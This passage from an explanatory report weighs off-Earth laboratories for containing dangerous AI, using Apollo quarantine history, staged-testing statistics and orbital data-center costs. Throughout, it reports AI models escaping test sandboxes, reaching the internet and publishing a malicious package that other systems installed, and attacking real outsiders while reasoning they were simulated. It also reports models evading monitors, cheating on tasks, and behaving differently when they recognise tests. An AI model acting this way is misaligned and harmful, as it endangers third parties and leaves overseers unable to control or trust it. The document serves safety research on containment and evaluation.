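| Flaw in the server that supplies software | Reproduced unless all the software travels with the laboratory |
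| Models exchanging messages with one another | Reproduced if they share a site |
| Internet access given on purpose | Reproduced |
| Nobody checking the records | Reproduced |

The advantage in the first row is modest. Engineers would have only one link to check, and they would probably check it more carefully because it was expensive and unusual. But a building on Earth could also be designed with a single link.

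Communication delay might have stopped the Mythos 5 attack. The model first reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. If each action in between had needed a reply from Earth, the waiting alone would have taken about an hour from the Moon and 24 days from Mars at its average distance (calculated). Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a limit of that length would have ended the attack from Mars long before the package was ready. A model that knew about the delay might have planned differently, such as by sending a program to do the work on Earth. Once the package was public, other companies' computers installed it without needing further messages from the model. The registry removed it within about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

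How long people took to notice matters more than any of these delays. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and Google learned of the May breaches about two months after they happened. Twenty-two minutes of warning from Mars would not have helped developers who weren't reading the records. Continuous monitoring would have helped a great deal wherever the computers were. However, Anthropic reports that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

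### Tests that recreate the incidents

After the incidents, Anthropic measured how often its models exploit a gap in their isolation when they find one. Its tests recreate parts of the incidents. They include a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems, and tasks that a model can complete only by probing or breaching the boundary of its sandbox. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most likely to act against outsiders or leave the sandbox.

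In the recreated capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The later models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Low rates are also hard to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

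The chance of an escape in any one run is roughly

p = a × b

where a is the chance that the barrier has an opening the model can find, and b is the chance that the model uses it. A test with a deliberate opening makes a close to 1 so that researchers can measure b. The fall from about 80% to about 30% is a large improvement in b, but it says nothing about a, which is what a strong barrier is supposed to reduce. Someone could build a better wall around Mythos 5, or put Mythos 5.1 behind a worse one, without changing either percentage.

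The two quantities are also partly linked. A more capable model finds openings that a weaker one would miss, so *a* can rise from one model to the next even if nobody changes the barrier. OpenAI's engineers didn't know about the flaw in their package server until their models had used it.

Even a rate far below 30% would matter to a laboratory that runs many tests. If a model went outside in 3% of scenarios, and the scenarios were independent, it would have about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 100 scenarios (calculated). Real tests rarely offer such easy openings. The first three Claude incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500 (calculated), but those six runs still affected three organisations.

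### The Apollo quarantine

Sixty years ago NASA faced a containment problem that resembles the off-planet proposals in reverse. Scientists thought astronauts might bring microbes back from the Moon, and that life on Earth would have no resistance to them. NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, where the crew would spend three weeks after the landing. During that time, technicians would expose plants and animals to Moon dust behind a biological barrier.

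In *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), the National Research Council judged the quarantine of lunar material a failure. The council concluded that any lethal microbes in the material would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston.

The failure in the Pacific resulted from a deliberate change of plan. Originally, a crane would lift the sealed capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the astronauts still inside. With only months to go, officials decided that a sealed capsule might suffocate the crew, or drown them if it sank. They chose instead to let the capsule take in outside air on its way down and to have the astronauts climb out at sea in protective suits that divers threw in to them. After the landing the astronauts found seawater in the suits, so the suits probably leaked. The rules also allowed an astronaut to leave quarantine for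 a hospital in a medical emergency. This exception would have covered an astronaut made gravely ill by something from the Moon, which was the situation the quarantine was for.

These decisions were defensible, because the crew was certainly in danger and the microbes probably didn't exist. The council accepts that NASA put the mission and the astronauts first because that was its assigned task. The managers of any laboratory with staff inside would face the same kind of choice and would probably make it the same way.

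In Houston the main shortage was time. NASA spent two years planning the laboratory, with no planning for quarantine until the second, then one year building it and two hiring and training staff. In a rehearsal in March 1969, four months before the landing, every laboratory in the building had a containment failure. In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (2023), the historian Dagomar Degroot, who has examined the records, contrasts NASA's assurances of impermeable safeguards with what happened. The autoclaves, which sterilise equipment with steam, had shown serious faults in tests for almost a year. Officials repeatedly warned that the faults needed fixing, but Degroot writes, in a passage quoted by IFLScience, that there was not enough time before Apollo 11 returned.

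Small breaches followed. A photographic technician picked up a film magazine and found Moon dust on his hand. Gloves on the sealed cabinets tore, and a leak from an autoclave's vacuum line sprayed four people. NASA quarantined exposed staff with the astronauts, so the procedure for handling known breaches worked to some extent. It could not address unreported breaches, and the National Research Council believes there were many of those.

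The council traces this silence to the staff's doubts about the quarantine. Many of the scientists thought the Moon was obviously sterile. They also knew that the capsule had been open to the air over the Pacific, and saw little point in following strict rules in Houston. The council concluded that people ordered to observe a quarantine also need a plan without obvious gaps and a clear explanation of it. It also recommended keeping the next facility simple. Some of the worst trouble had come from an ambitious vacuum chamber with built-in gloves, and storing the rocks in a vacuum had no particular benefit.

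### A quarantine laboratory in orbit

A few years later NASA considered moving the laboratory off the planet. Sixteen university professors spent ten weeks in the summer of 1978 at NASA's Ames Research Center designing a space station to examine soil from Mars. NASA's two Viking landers had found no clear evidence of life there, but they had sampled only a tiny fraction of the surface with automated equipment, so the designers treated any sample as dangerous until tests proved otherwise. Heating a sample on the way to Earth would have made it safe but ruined much of its scientific value. The remaining options were a sealed laboratory on Earth or one in orbit. The designers chose to study the orbiting one in detail partly because nobody had done so before.

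The scientists named the project Antaeus, after the giant in Greek myth who drew his strength from the ground and lost it when Hercules lifted him up. According to the American Historical Association, they imagined they could control the microbes by separating them from an Earth that could sustain them. The lunar proposal rests on the same hope, that an AI can be contained by denying it local resources.

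NASA's *Orbiting Quarantine Facility* (1981) sets out three barriers between a one-kilogram sample and the Earth. Sealed cabinets would hold the sample, a combination of equipment and procedures would separate the laboratory from the rest of the station, and the conditions of space would protect the Earth if both failed. Five people would live on board, about 300 kilometres up, and spend 60 days testing 100 grams of the sample, partly by exposing it to living cells from more than 100 species. If they found no life, the other 900 grams would go to laboratories on Earth.

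Two features of the plan would suit an AI laboratory. Crews would rehearse with samples from Earth for up to two years before anything arrived from Mars, far longer than the Houston staff had to correct their faults. If the laboratory module became contaminated, a rocket could push it into an orbit 8,000 kilometres up, where it would stay for a very long time. This would serve the same purpose as the destructive fail-safes in Mickens and colleagues' data center, but it would preserve the evidence.

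The weak point in the facility's isolation was traffic. A shuttle would bring supplies every month, and if the sample contained life, the work could continue for six and a half years and need about 80 deliveries. Each delivery or crew change would carry people or equipment back to Earth from a facility meant to keep a possibly unsafe sample away from it.

NASA never built the station. Funding for a mission to collect the samples did not come through, and the report came out three years late, in 1981. A later NASA panel recommended sealing the samples on Mars and opening them only in a laboratory on Earth with the highest level of biological containment. Spaceflight Now's *Report recommends quarantine of Mars samples* describes similar advice from the National Research Council, which also considered a laboratory in space and rejected it. SpaceWar explains that an orbiting laboratory would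 be very expensive and too small for anything but fairly superficial tests. The Antaeus report's lead author, DeVincenzi, was among those who pointed out problems with the idea.

In a May 2026 paper, which Gizmodo reported, Moxley and Ricciardi revived the idea of a containment laboratory on the Moon. According to McGill University's summary, they argue that no existing facility on Earth can guarantee to contain an unknown organism after an accident. That may well be true, but no facility on the Moon has a containment record to compare with those on Earth.

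### Why the barriers failed

In both Houston and the AI tests, people relaxed one barrier because of what they believed about another. Developers switched off the models' safeguards because the network was supposed to be sealed, and laboratory staff in Houston ignored the rules because they knew the capsule had not been kept sealed. Yudkowsky objected to treating barriers as independent because an agent strong enough to break one can probably break the next. These cases show that barriers can also fail together without such an agent, through the ordinary reasoning of the people who maintain them.

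People also cut corners when they believe that the danger isn't real. The geologists were sure that the Moon was lifeless. Anthropic admits that a test containing only fictional companies can look low-risk. People might take a laboratory on Mars more seriously at first, but after several years of uneventful tests its staff would have the same reasons to cut corners, and their distance from Earth would be another.

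Some things also have to cross the barrier for the work to continue. OpenAI's models got out through the route that brought in software, and Moon dust reached the technician's hand on a film magazine that NASA wanted developed. An AI laboratory off Earth would need software, replacement parts and new questions, and it would send back results. Its builders could reduce deliveries by sending a large stock of software and spare computers at the start, but the results would still have to come back.

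Most of these faults were easy to fix once found. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the day it discovered the first signs of internet access, and Irregular says it has corrected every known issue on its side. On Mars, a physical fault such as a cable in the wrong port might go unrepaired for years until someone visited, unless a robot could reach it. Engineers would have to find nearly all the mistakes before launch. The Houston rehearsals suggest this is possible only if the schedule leaves time to act on the findings.

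The comparison with microbes is imperfect, mostly in ways that suggest AI is harder to contain. A microbe gets through a torn glove only by chance, so many small leaks may let nothing out. OpenAI's models spent substantial computing time searching for a way onto the internet, so a single flaw was enough. A microbe also can't mislead the person inspecting it or travel by radio.

AI is easier to contain than a microbe in one respect, because it can be told that it has left the laboratory. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run and inserted a message explicitly stating that the system ahead was on the public internet, the model never uploaded its package by the original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when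 given three steps earlier. A supervisor's reminder sent from Mars would usually arrive many steps too late.

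## Can staged experiments show that the next step is safe?

In 2026, developers found gaps in their isolation only after capable models had gone through them. A staged programme tests for such gaps while the AI is still too weak to do much harm, and gives it more ability or freedom only after it has passed the previous stage. Garrett and the lunar plan both suggested something similar. The table shows one possible design, not a published plan.

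| Stage | What changes | Conditions | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | A weak model at a sealed site on Earth answers only yes or no | Staff detect every fault and escape route that a separate team has planted, and every shutdown works |
| 2 | Place | The same model works under the same rules on Mars | Results match stage 1 |
| 3 | Capability | A stronger model works on Mars, still answering yes or no | No forbidden action in an agreed number of trials |
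| 4 | Access | The same model may send short texts | No forbidden action, and independent readers find no manipulation |
| 5 | Place | The same model works under the same rules on the Moon | Results match stage 4 |

Changing one factor at a time makes a bad result easier to explain, but it leaves most combinations untested. If capability, access and closeness to Earth each have five levels, there are 125 combinations. A programme that goes from the lowest level of all three to the highest, raising one factor by one level at each stage, tests only 13 of them.

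The organisers also need to decide in advance what would end the programme. A broken sensor might only pause it, but an escape by a previously unknown route should end it. A falsified record should also end it, because every earlier pass depended on the records.

Real programmes have been less orderly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests after its incident with Mythos 5. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI made three promised changes before resuming: tighter control of internet access,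 monitoring during the tests, and a review of their design.

Both organisations decided what to change after something had gone wrong. That is hard to avoid when nobody foresaw the failure, but by then a team knows how burdensome each condition will be and may be tempted to choose easy ones. Even thresholds set in advance can be vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi asks what higher score would have made Anthropic apply its next threshold for biological risk. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that threshold, but doubts that testing each slightly stronger model in this way would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

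The stages also have to begin early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development.

### The case for starting with weak systems

*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a 2014 LessWrong essay, makes the fullest argument for this approach. It imagines a large government project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, creating artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can guarantee that it is safe. To improve itself without limit, an AI would need permission to change its own code, enough computing power and data, and the intelligence to make useful changes. Developers can directly restrict its access to its code and to these resources. The essay expects the necessary intelligence to come late, because prototypes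 are usually slow and poor. It therefore expects the first AGI to be more like the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, than like Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb.

Researchers might then have several years to experiment on a series of AGIs. They could set traps for malicious behaviour, find out how well they can read a system's thoughts, and see whether its safety rules survive when it modifies itself.

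Something like this period has arrived, since researchers have studied many generations of increasingly capable models, but it may not last. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. A speedup like that leaves people less time to learn from one generation before the next is ready, though it is far from unlimited self-improvement.

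Several commenters thought the essay too optimistic. One argued that the only practical route to AGI, apart from copying a human brain, might be a weaker system that improves itself. Such a system could go from below human ability to far above it before anyone intervened, and pausing to measure it often enough to catch the change would take too long. Another commenter doubted that a system less intelligent than its designers could build one more intelligent than them. The reply was that evolution, which is much less intelligent than people, had produced people.

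Distance makes it harder to time the pauses. If people on Earth have to approve each continuation, a system on Mars can be checked at most 57 times a day when the planet is at its average distance. Equipment on the site would have to catch a system that changed dangerously within ten minutes.

Another objection was that people need theoretical grounds for thinking each experiment safe before they run it. Before the first nuclear explosion, scientists used calculations to rule out that it would ignite the atmosphere. Before the Large Hadron Collider was switched on, they did the same for the risk that it would create a dangerous black hole. A defender of the essay answered that scientists could do these calculations only because they had working designs and results from smaller experiments.

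That answer is a good argument for stages if the small experiments reveal something that still holds at the next scale. Physics often has laws that hold across scales, but nobody has a comparable law for whether an AI will keep behaving well as it becomes more capable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence that justifies confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

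### How many clean trials are enough?

Turchin expects any containment to fail eventually, and so proposes running a powerful AI only a limited number of times. If each use has an independent chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of completing N uses without one is

(1 − p)^N

With p at 1 in 10,000 and N at 1,000, this is 90.5%, close to Turchin's figure of 90%. People could get more out of these uses by saving them for problems that weaker systems can't solve. Turchin suggests asking the AI once for a simpler program that searches for life-extending drugs, instead of asking it to do the search itself. Inspectors would then have to check that program, subject to the limits on checking that Alfonseca and colleagues describe.

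The result depends heavily on what counts as a use. Turchin counts each answer from a system that answers questions, and each movement of the wheel by a self-driving car. An AI that works independently may take many actions to fulfil one request. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 before it published its malicious package. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a run of that length would have a 13% chance of causing one (calculated).

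Turchin also limits how intelligent the AI may be. For the sake of argument, Turchin extends the IQ scale and supposes that people could consult an AI with an IQ of 100 a billion times without risking a takeover, but could not safely consult one with an IQ of 1,000 even once.

Somebody also has to show that the chance per use really is as low as 1 in 10,000. To establish this with 95% confidence, researchers need n trials without a failure, where

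(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

The next table gives the number of trials for several values of p, and the time spent waiting for signals if people on Earth must see each result before starting the next trial. All the figures are calculated.

| Chance of disaster per use | Chance of 1,000 uses without disaster | Clean trials needed | Waiting, Moon | Waiting, Mars at its farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
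| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 13 min | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 2.2 h | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 22 h | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 9 days | 25 years |

Mars is at its farthest only briefly, and at its average distance, 30,000 trials would involve about 17 months of waiting. If each trial lasts an hour, running 30,000 in a row takes 3.4 years even on Earth. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers were already getting far less time to study new models before release.

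A short run of successes is weak evidence that the next step is safe. Turchin mentions that the space shuttle worked on its first flight and failed on its 25th. By the formula above, 24 successful flights show only that the chance of failure is below about 12% per flight (calculated).

Running trials in parallel removes most of the waiting. With 1,000 copies of the AI working at once, 30,000 trials would take 30 rounds, with 22 hours of signal travel when Mars is at its farthest. With 30,000 copies, they would need only one 45-minute round trip, but researchers would lose the chance to stop at the first failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, researchers testing one copy at a time would see a failure after about 1,000 trials on average, whereas 30,000 simultaneous trials would produce about 30 failures before anyone on Earth knew of the first (calculated). The copies might also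 communicate, as OpenAI's models did through their message board.

Testing can also be riskier than the use it is meant to justify. If each use or trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 1,000 uses have about a 10% chance of causing at least one, while 30,000 trials have about a 95% chance. The trials make sense only if a failure during testing does much less harm than a failure in use, so the programme relies on its barriers from the first trial.

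### Barriers with a shared weakness

Turchin supposes that about 30 of the containment measures could operate independently, and that each would fail 90% of the time. The chance of them all failing together would then be 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, which is striking for such weak barriers. But this is the chance for a single attempt. If every attempt had the same odds, an AI that could try 16 times would have an even chance of getting out (calculated).

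Elsewhere, Turchin guesses that a boxing system might have about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. If a remote site is one such barrier, leaving it out would raise the overall chance of failure from 4.2% to 4.7% (calculated). On these assumptions, moving to Mars would reduce the risk about as much as any other item on the list.

The barriers may share a weakness, however. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI can defeat all of them, and that otherwise they fail independently, as Turchin assumes. The total chance of failure is then

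0.20 + 0.80 × 0.042 = 0.234

or about 23%. Doubling the number of barriers to 60 would reduce it only to 20.1% (calculated), so the builders would do better to look for whatever lets the AI defeat all the barriers at once.

Uncertainty about the quality of the barriers has a similar effect. Suppose each barrier fails 80% of the time if the designers understand the AI and always fails if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each barrier still has an average failure rate of 90%, but the chance that all 30 fail is now 50% (calculated).

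Staged experiments can uncover some of the ways barriers might fail together. Researchers could cut the power and see which alarms stop working, or ask a separate team to attack all the barriers together instead of one at a time. Several monitors built from the same AI model might all miss the same trick, even if each had done well when tested alone.

Such exercises need care because, as Turchin notes, the Chernobyl disaster happened during a simulated accident. Turchin also worries that owners with an elaborate containment system will feel safe enough to attempt more dangerous experiments.

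### Good behaviour for the test

All these calculations assume that the AI behaves in use as it did in the trials. An AI that waits until it is free before acting against people will pass every trial, whether there are 30 or 30,000.

Commenters on *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* considered an AI that only wants to make paperclips. It can't make any in its box, but if it pleases the people watching, they may release it or build more systems like it. One commenter thought this plausible only if the AI already understood people extremely well. Another replied that it might need very little understanding, because if the watchers keep the programs that look promising and halt the rest, an AI could try things at random and repeat whatever kept it running.

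Passing a test can slightly raise the probability that a system is deceptive. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being deceptive, a deceptive system always passes, and an honest one passes 90% of the time because it sometimes blunders. After a pass, the chance that the system is deceptive rises to 22% (calculated). A programme that discards every system that fails will therefore tend to keep the deceptive ones.

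The essay's author replied that the developers could use the tested version only for experiments, and consider releasing a later version with substantial changes. That gives the tested AI less reason to pretend, unless it cares whether its successors share its goals. But the version they eventually release will not have been through the same tests.

Models in 2026 often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports findings on this and related problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, states that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* relays that Apollo Research could not properly assess the alignment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, because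 it recognised tests so often.

Awareness of a test may not change a model's behavior, so it matters more how often that awareness affects the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures on this. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

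A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task containing a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds, researchers who had found that the sentence barely affected Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

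OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. In a test of whether the models respected warnings, the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

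The explanation seems to be that the models often misjudged what the testers wanted. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in a test, performance did not change significantly, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed it a great deal. This may explain peralice's result, because the added sentence revealed both that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour.

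Tests remain useful for comparing systems. OpenAI reports that models with better scores on the test still tended to do better in real use. But a staged programme needs an estimate of how often a system will do something dangerous outside the test. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied looked less safe in the test than they were in real use. The result from peralice suggests that a model that recognises a test may also look safer than it is. If so, 30,000 trials without a dangerous action cannot show that the rate in real use is below 1 in 10,000.

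Turchin expected an advanced AI to recognise a simulation but hoped that people could detect this by reading its thoughts. That is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this might also work out that it is being tested without writing that down.

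In another experiment, AISI asked Mythos 5.2 to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. It refused in 64% of runs. Of its attempts, 45% succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Models also make the opposite mistake of taking reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident, in which the model tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. In the recreations, it often reasoned on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour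 as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

This weakens another of Turchin's ideas, putting the AI inside several nested simulations. An AI that escaped from one could never be sure it had reached the real world, so it might behave well for fear of being switched off. But Mythos 5 used the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

### Whether a remote site gives the test away

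A laboratory on Mars would make it easier for an AI to recognise some tests. The AI could measure how long replies from Earth took, and over about 26 months it would see the round trip lengthen and shorten as the planets moved. If it could read temperature sensors, it might also notice a day about 40 minutes longer than Earth's. Operators could hide these clues by blocking the sensors and adding a delay so every reply took 45 minutes. But they could not make a system on Mars believe it was serving ordinary customers on Earth unless they simulated the customers too. OpenAI notes that models are getting better at noticing inconsistencies in simulated replies.

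The AI would learn even more from being moved closer to Earth. In the programme outlined above, the round-trip delay falls from as much as 45 minutes to less than 3 seconds between stages 4 and 5. An AI waiting for people to relax their control would know that they had begun. Operators on the Moon could hide the change by still taking 45 minutes to reply, but they would have to keep doing so until the AI had shown how it behaved there, and stage 5 would then not show how it behaves when replies come quickly.

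A remote site works better for testing an AI that is never going to leave. If the AI does all its real work on Mars, researchers can mix test questions with real ones, and every question arrives over the same link after the same delay. The AI then can't use a change of location to tell when testing has ended. But it could still learn from later questions which earlier ones were tests, because people will build on its answers to real questions and drop the test ones.

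## What would a laboratory off Earth cost, and could it be built?

Companies have started putting AI computers into space, but they want them to be well connected because they are selling the computing. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission gave SpaceX permission to launch up to one million data-center satellites for a planned network called Starmind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, partly because of the risk of collisions.

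The licence requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, half a million by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. Only about 17,000 satellites are in orbit today. Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026) notes that operators sometimes request more satellites than they intend to launch, and that Amazon and other critics thought deploying a million could take centuries.

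SpaceX plans to start well before the first deadline. In August, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the first launches would take place in the last quarter of 2027. They will carry a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, an AI computer that fills a whole rack, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX To Put Nvidia AI Chips In Orbit*. The design SpaceX showed in June gives each satellite 150 kilowatts of computing power, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). Jeff Bezos' company Blue Origin has applied for a similar licence and is waiting for an answer, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

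Google is further along but working on a much smaller scale. On 1 October 2026 it launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips and solar panels that produce about one kilowatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*. Two more satellites should follow in 2027 to test laser links. Techno-Science's *Google sent its AI chips into orbit* (2026) reports that by mid-October Google had confirmed that the first satellite was working but had not published performance figures for the chips.

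None of these projects would keep an AI contained. SpaceX's satellites will fly 500 to 1,002 kilometres up, so a signal from one directly overhead will take 1.7 to 3.3 milliseconds to reach the ground (calculated). According to a February notice from the FCC (2026), lasers will link them to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. An AI running on them would have about as much access to the outside world as one in an ordinary data center. The main difference is that nobody could easily reach the hardware to steal it or unplug it. But the projects do show what computing in space requires, which would also apply to a laboratory farther away.

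### What a megawatt weighs

In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at JPL, calculates what a spacecraft needs to deliver one megawatt to its computers, about as much as seven of SpaceX's satellites. He assumes an orbit in nearly constant sunlight. Pumps, electronics and other equipment raise the demand to 1.25 megawatts, which requires 5,640 square metres of solar panels.

Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from computers, but in a vacuum it can leave only as radiation. The area of radiator needed is

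A = P / (εησT⁴ − q)

where P is the heat in watts, T is the radiator's temperature in kelvins, ε is how well its surface emits heat, η is the effective share of its view that is open to space, σ is a physical constant, and q is the heat that each square metre absorbs from its surroundings. With a radiator at 350 K (77 °C), Turyshev's values give about 500 watts per square metre, so 1.25 megawatts needs 2,500 square metres.

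A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the heat it emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If it absorbed no heat, raising its temperature from 350 K to 400 K would cut its area by 41%. However, the chips have to be hotter than the radiator that cools them, and heat shortens their lives. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each SpaceX satellite would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. To get rid of 150 kilowatts, that radiator would have to run at about 67 °C under ideal conditions and about 99 °C under Turyshev's conditions (calculated), which would leave ordinary chips little margin.

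| Part of the spacecraft | Area per megawatt | Mass per kilowatt of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 5,640 m² | 16.9 kg |
| Radiators | 2,500 m² | 12.5 kg |
| Structure, propulsion, shielding, computer mountings and the rest | – | 5–30 kg |
| Total | – | 34–59 kg |

The table includes no batteries because the chosen orbit avoids the Earth's shadow. In an ordinary low orbit, with up to 35 minutes of darkness on each lap, batteries would add 5 to 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Better designs might save some mass. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite that spreads its chips and radiators over the same area as its solar panels, but calls designing it "a huge undertaking."

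Radiation also damages chips. Google tested one of its own in a proton beam and found no permanent failure at a dose of 15 kilorads, but the chip's memory began to malfunction at about 2 kilorads. Google expects a shielded chip to receive 0.75 kilorads in five years, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google outlines ‘Project Suncatcher’, a space-based AI data centre plan*. Turyshev uses a higher figure of about 5 kilorads for a similar orbit behind a few millimetres of aluminium, which is more than the dose at which the memory began to malfunction. The chips' lifespan may therefore depend on how much shielding the builders can afford to launch.

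Single particles can also flip bits in working chips, so the computers have to save their progress often and sometimes repeat work. These errors are a particular problem for a safety laboratory, because Babcock and colleagues want developers to be able to rerun any test and get the same result.

Limited data links to Earth are less of a problem for a containment laboratory than for a commercial one, because a containment laboratory should exchange little data anyway. In Turyshev's example, a laser that can send 200 gigabits per second averages only about 26 (calculated), because the satellite is often out of sight of a ground station or above clouds. Turyshev concludes that computing in orbit suits long jobs that exchange little data with Earth, such as training runs whose data was sent up in advance, and does not suit interactive services.

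### Competing with data centers on Earth

Turyshev's condition for an orbital data center to compete on cost with one on Earth is

(L + B) × m + C ≤ E

where L is the price of launching a kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of spacecraft, m is the mass per kilowatt, C is the cost per kilowatt of links and operations, and E is the cost per kilowatt of a facility on Earth. E excludes the chips, which both sites need, and is about $10,000 to $40,000. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and with nothing spent on links or operations, launching and building together can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram.

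SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch is $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, or about $3,360 per kilogram to low orbit, excluding the spacecraft. The Free Press Journal puts current launch prices lower, at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram. Google expects AI clusters in space to become feasible around 2035, but only if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram.

Breakdowns and ageing chips raise the relative cost of computing in orbit. If 10% of the surviving equipment fails for good each year, computing delivered over five years costs 27% more than it would with no failures. If chips on Earth also improve by 20% a year while those in orbit stay the same, the increase in relative cost rises to 93%.

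A laboratory for dangerous AI would not have to pass this test, since its owners would be paying for isolation. But they would still have to pay the difference, and most of the equipment would be the same.

### Repairs and new chips

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) describes a one-megawatt cluster with 200 replaceable five-kilowatt computing units and hundreds of storage modules, valves, pumps and power converters. After launch, robots would carry out about 400 replacements a year. Only about 70 would follow a failure or the end of a part's life, and the rest would be planned, mostly to install newer computing and storage equipment. With robots, spare parts and a reserve spacecraft, the cluster would weigh 50 to 75 tonnes, which is more than the figures in the table above.

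Some faults develop too quickly for people to respond. A 25-kilogram computing unit that loses its coolant heats up by about 0.4 °C per second, so it would use up a safety margin of 25 °C in about a minute. Even on the Moon, where a signal takes about a second to arrive, the equipment would have to switch itself off.

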